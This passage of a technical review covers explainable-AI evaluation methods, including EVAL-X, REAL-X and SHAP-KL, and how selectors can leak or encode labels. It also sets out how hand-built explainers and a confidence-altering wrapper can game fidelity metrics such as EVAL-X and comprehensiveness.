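Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test removes the selected features and retrains the classifier on the rest, so the classifier can infer the encoded label from which features are missing. Accuracy after removal is also hard to interpret for a one-pixel explanation, because the digit is still legible without that pixel.

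A classifier trained only on complete images would not have learned the code, but an image with 783 missing pixels would be unlike its training images, just as the damaged photographs were unlike those used to train the ImageNet classifier.

### How EVAL-X works

EVAL-X uses an evaluator, a separate model that never trains with the selector. The evaluator does train on masked inputs, but the masks come from coin flips. For each training input, every feature has a 50 per cent chance of staying visible, regardless of the other features, the input and the label. If r is such a random mask, the evaluator's objective is:

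maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ]

The best possible evaluator outputs the true probability of each label given the shown values. One reason is that the average log-probability is highest when the output equals the true probability. If 70 per cent of the cases with certain shown values are positive, an output of 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61, while 0.9 gives −0.76 and 0.5 gives −0.69.

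The other reason is that a random mask reveals nothing about the input. Among the images in which pixel 8 happens to be visible, 7s are no more common than in the whole collection. Therefore:

P(y | x_v = a, r = v) = P(y | x_v = a)

The coin flips do not depend on the digit, so the evaluator has no code to learn from them. When later given a mask from L2X, it should respond only to the value of the visible pixel.

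The difference can be large with the digit code. If the selector is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other nine digits, the joint predictor's average log-probability is about −0.20. Because the visible pixel is always black, an ideal evaluator gives each digit a probability of about 0.1 and scores −2.30.

To apply the test, an experimenter trains the evaluator once and gives it the selected features from each test input. Jethani and colleagues call the evaluator's accuracy on these features eACC. They treat an eACC far below the accuracy of the selector's own predictor as a sign of encoding. Hsia and colleagues later built encoded explanations of film reviews that pass this test.

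The guarantee applies to an ideal evaluator, but a real one must handle every subset of features with a single network. With 784 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets. A random mask shows about 392 pixels and rarely fewer than 350. The chance that it shows exactly one is about 1 in 10²³³, so the evaluator will never see such a mask in training. Its response to L2X's single pixel therefore depends on how well it generalizes from images with hundreds of visible pixels. Sampling masks that show few pixels more often in training would help, and the independence argument would still hold as long as the masks did not depend on the input.

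### From a test to a training method

An experimenter could keep joint training and use EVAL-X to pick the best of several trained selectors. Jethani and colleagues warn that this would depend on poor optimization, because a fully optimized joint selector encodes the label or leaves out control-flow features. REAL-X changes the training instead:

selector: maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s| ]

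predictor: maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ]

The selector's objective is the same as in joint training, but the predictor now learns only from random masks, like the evaluator in EVAL-X. If the selector starts to show pixel 8 for every image of a 7, the predictor does not adapt to this signal, so the selector gains nothing from it. One can alternate between training the two networks or finish training the predictor before the selector, and Jethani and colleagues report similar results for both.

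REAL-X can also reward the selector for showing a control-flow feature. Suppose half of the patients have abnormal troponin, survival and death are equally common, the relevant image indicates the correct outcome 90 per cent of the time, and the other image is uninformative. If the input identifies the relevant image, a predictor can use a probability of 0.9, for an average score of −0.33. A REAL-X predictor given only a heart scan has no information about whether the scan is relevant, so it should use 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, for an average score of −0.44.

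Showing troponin therefore improves the selector's score by about 0.12, so the selector shows it if λ is smaller than that. If λ is larger, the selector shows only the image, and its choice of image again reveals the hidden result. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that optimizing the EVAL-X score under a size limit can produce an encoding explanation.

### Results on artificial data

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a joint method they built as a control. BASE-X uses the same optimization technique and penalty as REAL-X, so a difference in their results should come from how each method trains its predictor.

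The first experiments used three artificial datasets in which the relevant features are known. Each input has eleven random numbers. The sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas produces the label, but the number itself appears in neither formula, so it is purely a control-flow feature. In the first dataset, one formula uses features 1 and 2 and the other uses features 3 to 6. The second dataset pairs features 1 and 2 with 7 to 10, and the third pairs 3 to 6 with 7 to 10. The false discovery rate in the table is the share of shown features that were irrelevant. All figures are percentages, listed in the order of the three datasets.

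| Method | How often it showed feature 11 | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 |
| L2X | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 | 22.0 / 20.2 / 19.0 |
| INVASE | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 1.1 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 |

REAL-X always showed the control-flow feature, while the joint methods usually left it out. According to Lemma 2, the joint methods should never show it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to the fixed number of features in L2X. In the third dataset, for example, L2X had to show five features although each formula used only four, so it could include feature 11 without leaving out any of those four.

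The fixed number of features also explains much of L2X's high false discovery rate. In the first dataset, L2X selected four features for every input, but the formula used only two for half of the inputs. A selector that always left out feature 11 would have a false discovery rate of about 25 per cent, close to the measured 22.0.

REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to its predictor also having to work on random selections. The predictor has to spread its capacity over 2,048 possible masks, whereas a predictor trained jointly with its selector can specialize in the few masks the selector uses. REAL-X was also slightly less accurate than INVASE on two of the three datasets, with 70.1 against 71.3 per cent on the first.

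EVAL-X accuracy was much less sensitive to missing control-flow features than these rates might suggest. On the first dataset, it was 68.6 per cent for REAL-X and 68.5 per cent for BASE-X, even though BASE-X omitted the control-flow feature, feature 11, in 65 per cent of cases. The gaps were wider on the other two datasets, but REAL-X never led by more than 2.4 percentage points. Someone who saw only these accuracies would have little reason to suspect that BASE-X was omitting the control-flow feature.

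### Results on digits and X-rays

The methods differed far more on images. Besides the digits, Jethani and colleagues used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them labelled with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The test set had 300 X-rays. The selectors showed or hid blocks of pixels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each method's own predictor and of the EVAL-X evaluator.

| Method | Digits: own predictor | Digits: EVAL-X | X-rays: own predictor | X-rays: EVAL-X |
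|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8 | – | 78.0 | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |

L2X had the most accurate predictor on digits after the whole-image model, but its EVAL-X accuracy was 11.4 per cent. Always answering "1", the most common digit in the MNIST test set, would give the same accuracy. This is what one would expect if the visible pixel carried no evidence.

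BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s, much like the empty mask in the discussion of Lemma 1. REAL-X selected pixels along the whole digit or in places that distinguish it from similar digits. BASE-X and REAL-X use the same optimization technique and penalty, so the nearly 30-point difference in their EVAL-X accuracy is good evidence that joint training caused the problem.

INVASE's drop is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observed that it selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that never changes cannot encode anything. If INVASE's masks were almost constant, an ideal evaluator should have come close to the 93.1 per cent that INVASE's own predictor achieved. Either small variations in the masks carried a code or the evaluator predicted poorly from those particular pixels, and the two accuracies alone do not show which.

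REAL-X also lost 7.1 points on digits, even though its predictor and the evaluator train on the same kind of random masks. This is likely because the selector learned to exploit mistakes that its own predictor made but the separately trained evaluator did not.

On the X-rays, guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent. The three joint methods scored between 51.7 and 54.0 per cent on EVAL-X, and REAL-X scored clearly higher, at 70.3 per cent. With only 300 test images, the differences between the three joint methods could easily be due to chance.

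Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 X-rays from the test set, with ties possible. For each X-ray, they saw the four selections in random order and judged which gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. Doctors make this diagnosis by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, and REAL-X tended to show the edges of the heart.

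The radiologists did not know any code the selector might have used to convey the label, so their preference suggests that REAL-X's selections contained visible evidence. But the selector may not have chosen those areas for the reasons a radiologist would. It could detect an enlarged heart from one part of the image and then select another part that a doctor finds convincing.

REAL-X leaves this possibility open because its selector still reads the whole input before choosing what to show. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) argue in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* that random masks help but don't fix the underlying problem. They prove that a selector is free of leakage only if the probability of each mask depends solely on the values that the mask shows. Their method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden, uses only the values already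 visible to decide what to show next, and never hides a feature once it has been shown. SUWR could use troponin to choose between a heart scan and a chest X-ray only after showing the troponin result, which would then stay in the explanation.

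## Attribution maps that favour the class they are asked about

In the previous two sections, the leak arose because a selector and a predictor were trained together. Explanations of an ordinary, fixed classifier can also leak the label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) trace this leak to the way the most widely used attribution methods explain one chosen class at a time.

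### One map per class

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all score features for a chosen class. If the class is pneumonia, they give high scores to the features that make pneumonia more likely. They usually rank the same patient's features differently if the class is a cold. Jethani and colleagues call such methods class-dependent.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. It adds a feature to many different subsets of the other features and averages the change in the class's probability. A feature that lowers the probability gets a negative score. Grad-CAM works on image networks and combines their internal feature maps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives the formula for class c:

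Grad-CAM(x, c) = ReLU( Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ )

Aᵢ is a feature map, and wᵢ is the average rate at which the score for class c rises with the values in that map. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a region that counts against the class looks the same as one that doesn't matter.

An explanation that keeps only the highest-scoring features therefore tends to drop the evidence against the chosen class. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital discharge note containing the words "denies chest pain". Given the full note, the patient has a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital. Without the word "denies", it may appear to be 80 per cent.

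### A two-class example

The proof uses two features. The first is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is always 0.5, and the probability of class A is the average of the two. If the first feature is 0.2, class A has probability 0.35 and class B has probability 0.65. The second feature never changes, so on its own it leaves both classes at 0.5.

For class A, SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15 and the second a score of 0. An explanation limited to one feature therefore shows the second, and the probability of class A appears to be 0.5 instead of 0.35. For class B, the scores are 0.15 and 0, so the explanation shows the first feature and the probability of class B remains 0.65. The probabilities from these two explanations of the same input add up to 1.15.

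Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores would avoid the problem here, because the first feature would rank highest for both classes. But Jethani and colleagues rank by signed score, and Grad-CAM discards negative values before the ranking.

### Why the true label makes the leak worst

An experimenter who knows the true label may ask for the map of that class. In the example, the true class is A in 35 per cent of the cases where the first feature is 0.2. The explanation then shows the constant when the answer is A and the first feature when it is B. The average log-probabilities of the true class are:

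whole input: 0.35 ln 0.35 + 0.65 ln 0.65 = −0.65

one feature: 0.35 ln 0.5 + 0.65 ln 0.65 = −0.52

A single feature scores higher than the whole input, even though the probabilities for the whole input are exactly right. It scores higher because the explainer used the label to choose it. An EVAL-X evaluator does not prevent this, because the visible values themselves were selected to favour that label.

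Explaining the predicted class instead removes the advantage on average. The prediction is computed from the input, so the explanation cannot contain information about the label that the input lacks. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with a perfect evaluator, the average score of such explanations cannot exceed that of the full input.

They can still mislead in individual cases. In a second example, each of the two features is 0 or 1, and the first is 1 in 80 per cent of cases. Class 1 is certain when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. Otherwise it has a probability of 0.5, and two other classes share the rest, so the model always predicts class 1. The explanation shows the first feature if it is 1 and the second feature otherwise.

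| First feature | Second feature | Class 1, full input | Feature shown | Class 1, shown feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | First | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | First | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Second | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Second | 0.90 |

In the last row, class 1 looks 90 per cent likely when its real probability is 50 per cent. A doctor who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes could be misled in the same way. If the model puts the risk of death at 52 per cent and the highlights explain that prediction, the doctor may miss the passages that point towards survival.

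### Scores that reward overconfidence

Some common scores for image maps count this effect as a success. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) compares the model's confidence in a class on the full image, Y, with its confidence when it sees only the highlighted regions, O:

average drop = average of max(0, Y − O) / Y

increase in confidence = share of images for which O > Y

Under the average drop metric, a fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50 per cent, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.80 counts as no drop. The increase in confidence metric counts that rise as a success. On ImageNet, confidence rose for 17.05 per cent of images with Grad-CAM++ and 13.42 per cent with Grad-CAM. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports 46 per cent for a related method, Score-CAM, on one network.

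Hiding a distracting background can make a model more confident for good reason, which is the argument for the second score. But confidence also rises when the map hides evidence for another class. Both scores remain in use, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). In *EXP-CAM* (2025), the explanation of a photograph of an aircraft carrier removes the waves and raises confidence from 0.76 to 0.81, which the paper cites as a strength.

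### Keeping the whole distribution

Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which produce one map per input and consider the probabilities of all classes together. These methods favour features that keep the probabilities close to those for the full input. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the probability of class y given the full input and Q(y) is its probability given the shown features, then:

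KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. For the patient with a 55 per cent chance of readmission, an explanation that suggests 80 per cent has a divergence of 0.159, and one that suggests 60 per cent has a divergence of 0.005. A method that scored explanations only by their support for readmission would rank the 80 per cent explanation higher.

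The ideal map minimizes this divergence, averaged over all inputs and all sizes of explanation:

minimize E[ KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | top n% of features in x) ) ]

Jethani and colleagues prove that this map also gets the best possible evaluation score if the evaluator is perfect and the explainer doesn't know the true label. For any input, the expected log-probability of the label equals the negative divergence plus a term that does not depend on the explanation.

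REAL-X, from the previous section, also counts as distribution-aware. The definition does not rule out encoding, and Puli and colleagues found it in REAL-X's explanations.

### SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL

Picking the top n per cent of features is an all-or-nothing step, so ordinary gradient training cannot minimize the ideal objective directly. SHAP-KL uses Shapley values instead, and changes what they measure. The value of a subset s is no longer the probability of one class but the negative divergence:

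v(s) = −KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | features in s) )

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on randomly masked inputs, as in EVAL-X.
2. For the input to be explained, compute the probabilities from all the features.
3. Sample many subsets, mostly very small or very large ones, and compute v for each.
4. Find one score φᵢ per feature so that the scores in each subset add up as nearly as possible to the subset's gain over showing nothing.

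The last step minimizes the average of this error over the sampled subsets:

( v(s) − v(nothing) − Σ φᵢ for the features in s )²

The scores must also add up to the total gain from showing the model the whole input. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* that this total is the divergence between the resulting prediction and the overall class frequencies.

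In the two-class example, showing nothing and showing the constant both leave each class with a probability of 0.5, a divergence of 0.046 from the correct probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Showing the first feature reduces the divergence to zero. SHAP-KL therefore gives the first feature a score of 0.046 and the constant a score of 0, and it does not require choosing a class to explain.

SHAP-KL solves a new fitting problem for every input, whereas FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output the scores directly, as in *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021). Each training step draws an input and a random subset of its features, and the network proposes a score for every feature. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the same squared error. If the scores don't add up to the required total, FastSHAP's correction divides the difference equally among the features. FastSHAP outputs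 a separate map for each class, while FastSHAP-KL outputs only one. For 2,500 retinal photographs, SHAP-KL needed about 106 hours and FastSHAP-KL about half a minute, after 49 hours of training.

### Results on medical data

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three tasks:

- detecting a delay in the heart's electrical signal, called right bundle branch block, from 21,430 heart recordings (ECGs)
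- grading diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from 88,702 retinal photographs
- predicting readmission within 30 days from 5,926 discharge notes

For each method, they showed the evaluator a growing share of the features, from none to all, with the highest-ranked first, and recorded the average log-probability of the true label. The method's score is the area under the resulting curve, called iAUC. It is at most 0, and higher is better.

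On all three tasks, many of the class-dependent methods scored higher with a subset of the features than with the full set when they explained the true label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally did not. The same difference appeared on CIFAR-10 photographs between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, a class-dependent version of SHAP that also uses a model trained on random masks.

The table shows iAUC when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class instead. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both average the gradients of the class's score over altered copies of the input.

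| Method | Type | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| FastSHAP | Class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP-S | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | Class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
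| LIME | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | Class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | Class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | Class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

A distribution-aware method came first on two tasks, but on heart recordings REAL-X led Grad-CAM by only 0.001, well within the margin of error. The fairest comparisons are SHAP-KL with SHAP-S and FastSHAP-KL with FastSHAP, because the methods in each pair differ mainly in their value function. The distribution-aware KL versions did better on heart recordings and retinal photographs and slightly worse on discharge notes. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461.

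These results don't contradict the proof that the ideal map is distribution-aware, since neither SHAP-KL nor FastSHAP-KL optimizes iAUC directly. Shapley values average over all subsets of features, whereas iAUC uses only the subsets made up of the top-ranked features.

### The retinal result

On the retinal photographs, FastSHAP-KL scored slightly higher with some of the features than with all of them. SHAP-KL did the same on the discharge notes. Neither method uses the true label, so this would be impossible with a perfect evaluator.

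Jethani and colleagues concluded that the evaluator's probabilities were wrong for some subsets. Puli and colleagues later gave the same explanation, suggesting that an evaluator can go wrong because it estimates uncertainty poorly or relies on misleading shortcuts in the data. To show how much damage such errors could do, they describe an evaluator that wrongly treats one noise feature as proof of class 1 and another as proof of class 0. An explainer that works out the class from the real evidence can then show the matching noise feature and get a perfect score.

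The make-up of the retinal test set may have contributed. In the full collection, 73.5 per cent of the photographs show healthy eyes, but the test set had equal numbers of all five grades. The proof assumes that the evaluator has learned the probabilities that apply to the test cases. Five of the ten methods had an iAUC below −1.61, the score for giving every grade a probability of 20 per cent, which suggests that the evaluator's probabilities fitted the test set poorly. Jethani and colleagues checked that the evaluator matched the original classifier on full images, but they used a measure of how well a model ranks cases, which can be high even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

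They also used the excess to estimate how much of the class-dependent methods' advantage was real leakage. The excess was smaller for the distribution-aware methods, so they attributed most of the class-dependent excess to leakage. This inference is plausible but not conclusive, because the methods show the evaluator different subsets, and its errors may be larger on some than on others. A method that searches for support for the true label may also favour subsets on which the evaluator overestimates that label.

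### When a class-specific map is the right tool

Sometimes the question is about one class. A doctor may want to know what evidence supports a diagnosis of pneumonia, whether or not it is the most likely one. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to know which parts of molecules help stop bacteria from growing. In such cases they recommend explaining the same class for every input, so that the choice of class reveals nothing about a particular case. A distribution-aware map answers questions about one class less well. In the two-class example, the score of 0.046 shows that the first feature matters, but not that it counts against class A.

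A map for one diagnosis does not show how likely that diagnosis is, so the reader also needs the maps for competing diagnoses. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) warns that explaining only the predicted class discards evidence for the others. Jethani and colleagues doubt that users can realistically compare a map for every class. Comparing two classes directly is a narrower task. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that fur texture may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

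Class-specific maps may also be less specific than they appear. *CASE* (2025) found that popular methods often highlight similar regions for a model's first and second choices, even when the two classes have little in common. Its own method reduces the overlap by comparing the network's activity for the predicted class with its activity for a set of other classes. According to Jethani and colleagues, it is still unclear how best to score a class-specific explanation, because iAUC measures how well the shown features preserve the probabilities of all the classes.

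## Encoded movie-review explanations that pass EVAL-X

EVAL-X trains its evaluator on random masks, so the evaluator cannot learn a private code, such as a comma that stands for a negative review. Hsia and colleagues showed that an explainer can pass the test without such a code by first predicting the label and then showing words that usually go with it. They tried two ways of choosing these words on ERASER's film reviews, using 1,600 reviews for training and 200 for testing.

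### The encoding cutoff

Jethani and colleagues treated it as a sign of encoding when the evaluator was much less accurate than the selector's own predictor, but they did not say how large the fall in accuracy had to be. Hsia and colleagues chose 10 per cent and called the resulting threshold the encoding cutoff. EVAL-X fails to detect an encoded explanation when the evaluator's accuracy stays above this cutoff.

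The film-review classifier, a BERT model, labelled 92.5 per cent of the test reviews correctly. If the allowed drop of 10 per cent means percentage points, the cutoff is 82.5 per cent. By the same rule, L2X's one-pixel digit code fails EVAL-X because it lost 84.6 points, and REAL-X passes because it lost 7.1 points on the digits.

### Choosing words by their association with the label

The first scheme needs only word counts. For each token (a word or part of a word) and each label, the experimenter computes a ratio from the training reviews:

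ratio = frequency of the token in reviews with this label / frequency in reviews with the other label

If "dreadful" occurred in 6 per cent of negative reviews and 1 per cent of positive ones, its ratio for the negative label would be 6. To explain a new review, the scheme does the following:

1. The classifier reads the full review and predicts a label.
2. The explainer ranks the review's tokens by their ratio for that label.
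3. It shows the k tokens with the highest ratios, where the experimenter chooses k.
4. A fixed code book turns the shown tokens back into the predicted label.

The code book recovered the predicted label every time, so the whole system was exactly as accurate as the original classifier.

The explainer uses nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. If two classifiers predict the same label for a review, the explainer therefore gives the same explanation for both, even if one relied on the reviewer's verdict and the other on the director's name. In Hsia and colleagues' view, an explanation made this way encodes the prediction.

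### Searching for words that work on the evaluator

The second scheme uses the evaluator to choose the explanation. Someone who has the evaluator's weights can feed it the tokens of a review one at a time and show any token that makes it output the classifier's predicted label. Hsia and colleagues point out that the evaluator's accuracy would then match the classifier's exactly, with only one token shown. This assumes that every review contains such a token.

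An explainer without access to the evaluator's weights can train its own copies, since the training recipe is simple and the data are the classifier's own training set. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies from different random starting points and used a majority vote of their outputs to choose the tokens and the final prediction. They then scored the result with a fifth evaluator that they had not used to make these choices.

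### Results by explanation length

The table gives the evaluator's accuracy in per cent. The association figures are averages over five evaluators, with the spread between them.

| Tokens shown | Word association | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 ± 6.4 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 77.6 ± 6.5 | – |
| 10 | 83.7 ± 5.4 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 89.4 ± 2.6 | – |
| 50 | 91.7 ± 1.2 | 83.0 |
| 70 | – | 87.5 |
| 100 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 91.0 |

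EVAL-X detected the word-association encoding at one and five tokens but missed it at ten or more. The ten-token score is only 1.2 points above the cutoff, and the spread suggests that some of the five evaluators fell below it. From 20 tokens onwards, the scores are well above the cutoff. The low score at one token may be due to rare words. A surname that occurs in three positive reviews and no negative ones has an extremely high ratio, but an evaluator will have learned little about it.

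Majority voting passed at 50 tokens by one review, with 166 of 200 (83.0 per cent) against a cutoff of 165 (82.5 per cent). If the 10 per cent were a proportion of the classifier's accuracy rather than percentage points, the cutoff would be 83.25 per cent and this result would fail. Majority voting also passed with one token, where the system's own accuracy was only 89.0 per cent and the cutoff was therefore 79.0 per cent.

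Using one copy of the evaluator was less reliable than using four. With one token, the single copy gave an average evaluator accuracy of 82.1 per cent, but the spread was 11 points, so success depended heavily on which evaluator was used for scoring.

Hsia and colleagues did not test LIME, REAL-X or any other ordinary explainer with the same evaluators. Their results show that encoded explanations can pass, but not whether they score better or worse than non-encoded explanations of the same length.

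### Why random masks do not prevent this

Training on random masks prevents the evaluator from learning anything from a selector's choices. The evaluator still learns how words relate to the label, which it must do to estimate the label's probability given the visible words. For example, the word "dreadful" does make a negative label more likely.

In the earlier review about a terrible day and a film that was "not great", the association scheme would probably show "terrible". The evaluator would correctly estimate that reviews containing this word are usually negative, even if the word did not affect the prediction for this review.

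Encoding is easy in long reviews because most contain both positive and negative words. If a review contains both "superb" and "dreadful", the explainer can make the evaluator predict either label by choosing which word to show, since the evaluator doesn't see the other one.

Measuring accuracy also favours the encoded explanations. Suppose that each chosen token raises the evaluator's confidence in the predicted label to only 60 per cent, and that the prediction is right 92.5 per cent of the time. The evaluator then matches the classifier's accuracy of 92.5 per cent. Its average log-probability is 0.925 ln 0.6 + 0.075 ln 0.4 = −0.54, whereas a predictor that stated 92.5 per cent confidence would score −0.27. Log-probability would therefore penalise a weakly associated token when accuracy does not. It would be less effective against ten strongly associated words, which can make the evaluator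 much more confident. In their later reply, Puli and colleagues distinguish two properties that a test can have. The first is that no encoding explanation can reach the best possible score, which they prove for EVAL-X with log-probabilities. The second is that every encoding explanation ranks below every non-encoding one, which is not true of EVAL-X.

How serious the failure is depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which words in a review go with a negative rating might accept "dreadful" as a crude answer. Hsia and colleagues observe that EVAL-X assesses how well an explanation justifies the label more than how well it explains the model. For someone who wants to know why a particular classifier made its prediction, the association scheme provides no information beyond the prediction.

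### A wrapper that changes the model's confidence

Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, which raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, leaves those explanations alone and alters the model that produces the score. It relies on the fact that highlighted words, and the text left after removing them, look unlike complete reviews. They trained a second BERT model, the case detector, to recognize five kinds of input:

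- a complete review
- the highlighted words of a review predicted positive, or of one predicted negative
- the remaining words of a review predicted positive, or of one predicted negative

The wrapper passes complete reviews to the original classifier. It returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted label when given only the highlighted words, and 0 when given only the remaining words. If the classifier's confidence on the full review is c, a perfect detector gives a comprehensiveness of c and a sufficiency of 1 − c, with sufficiency defined so that higher is better. The two add up to 1, the highest possible total.

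Sufficiency for the attention-based explanations barely changed, from −0.11 to −0.09. Across the four explainers tested, the original classifier was already 85.8 per cent confident on the highlighted words alone, so sufficiency had little room to improve. The wrapper cut confidence on the remaining words from 77.7 to 1.6 per cent. With the wrapper, even random highlights scored well above 0.38 on comprehensiveness, which was LIME's score without it.

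Predictions and explanations stayed almost entirely the same, because the detector recognized 99 per cent of complete inputs on average across datasets and explainers. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail against explainers whose masked inputs resemble ordinary text. They also note that *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) had suggested adding randomly masked copies of the inputs to the training data. This would make scores easier to interpret for a model without a detector, but it would not stop anyone from adding one.

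The wrapper is not a case of encoding, since the highlighted words are the same as before and reveal no more about the label. It also would not work against EVAL-X, which computes its score with a separate evaluator and does not use the original classifier's confidence on fragments.

### Would ordinary training find the same solution?

Hsia and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to both sets of scores and conclude that neither is suitable as a benchmark. They see nothing wrong with optimizing a benchmark within its rules, since that is what benchmarks are for. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, required advances in computer vision. But a researcher can raise these explanation scores with word counts or a case detector, without anyone understanding the classifier better.

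The argument is sound for benchmarks, where people compete for high scores, and one counterexample is enough to show that an explanation can pass EVAL-X and still contain encoding. But Hsia and colleagues designed both encoding schemes by hand, so their results cannot show how often training would lead a selector to something similar. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) defines a related weakness in tests of written explanations. A test is gameable to a given score if some model could reach that score with explanations that carry no information about what affected its predictions, whether or not any training process would produce such a model. *Hide&Seek* proves that selectors can leak information, but cautions that training may settle on another solution first.

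Zhou and Shah (2022) provide some evidence that optimizing a score need not corrupt the explanations. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, they searched directly for the word rankings with the best combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a fixed sentiment classifier, building rankings one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.033, where lower is better. The rankings also did well on average on other scores and in tests with known answers, and Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the rankings exploited quirks of the classifier. However, the classifier never changed during the search, so it could not learn a code or adjust its confidence as the wrapper does.

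Whether a selector trained jointly with a predictor passes EVAL-X depends on the kind of encoding. Joint training doesn't involve the evaluator, so it doesn't optimize the selector to pass EVAL-X, and the codes it found in digits and X-rays failed clearly. But some encoding from joint training would have passed the 10-point cutoff. On Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, INVASE, L2X and BASE-X usually omitted the control-flow feature, but their choice of other features revealed its value. The largest fall in accuracy was 4.5 points, for INVASE on the first dataset. Baseline accuracy on that task was only about 71 per cent, so a fixed 10-point threshold was far too lenient.

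REAL-X comes closer to Hsia and colleagues' second scheme, because its predictor is trained on random masks, like the evaluator. The selector is therefore in effect trained against a copy of the evaluator, although nobody intends to cheat. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on images made of four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to showing one patch, REAL-X always showed the relevant animal picture and hid the colour that made it relevant. Ordinary training can therefore produce encoding even against a predictor trained on random masks, at least when the size limit is too small to show all the relevant features.

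## A formal definition of encoding and the STRIPE-X score

Puli and colleagues give one statistical definition of encoding that covers the one-pixel digit code, the hidden troponin test and the film reviews reduced to words like "dreadful". They use it to work out which fidelity scores can detect encoding, and they propose a new score, STRIPE-X, that subtracts a penalty for encoding.

### Values and choices

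The reader of an explanation learns the values of the shown features, and also that the selector chose to show those features and no others. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values and y the label. Let E_v be 1 if the selector chooses exactly v for an input, and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if the following holds for explanations that occur with some positive probability:

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

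The left side is the probability of the label given both the values and the choice, and the right side is the probability given only the values. In the pneumonia code, the left side is much higher when the selector shows height.

Puli and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to two conditions both being true. First, the shown values do not determine whether the selector would choose v. Second, among inputs that share those values, the label's distribution depends on whether the selector chose v.

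A selector that always shows the same features does not encode, because its choice never varies. A selector that picks between two features according to an irrelevant random number doesn't encode either, because its choice is unrelated to the label. The second selector would break the stricter rule of Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, which lets a mask's probability depend only on the values the mask shows.

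If an explanation does not encode, the values it shows contain everything it reveals about the label. An encoding explanation hides features that influenced which features were shown and that are also informative about the label, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the hidden features are irrelevant.

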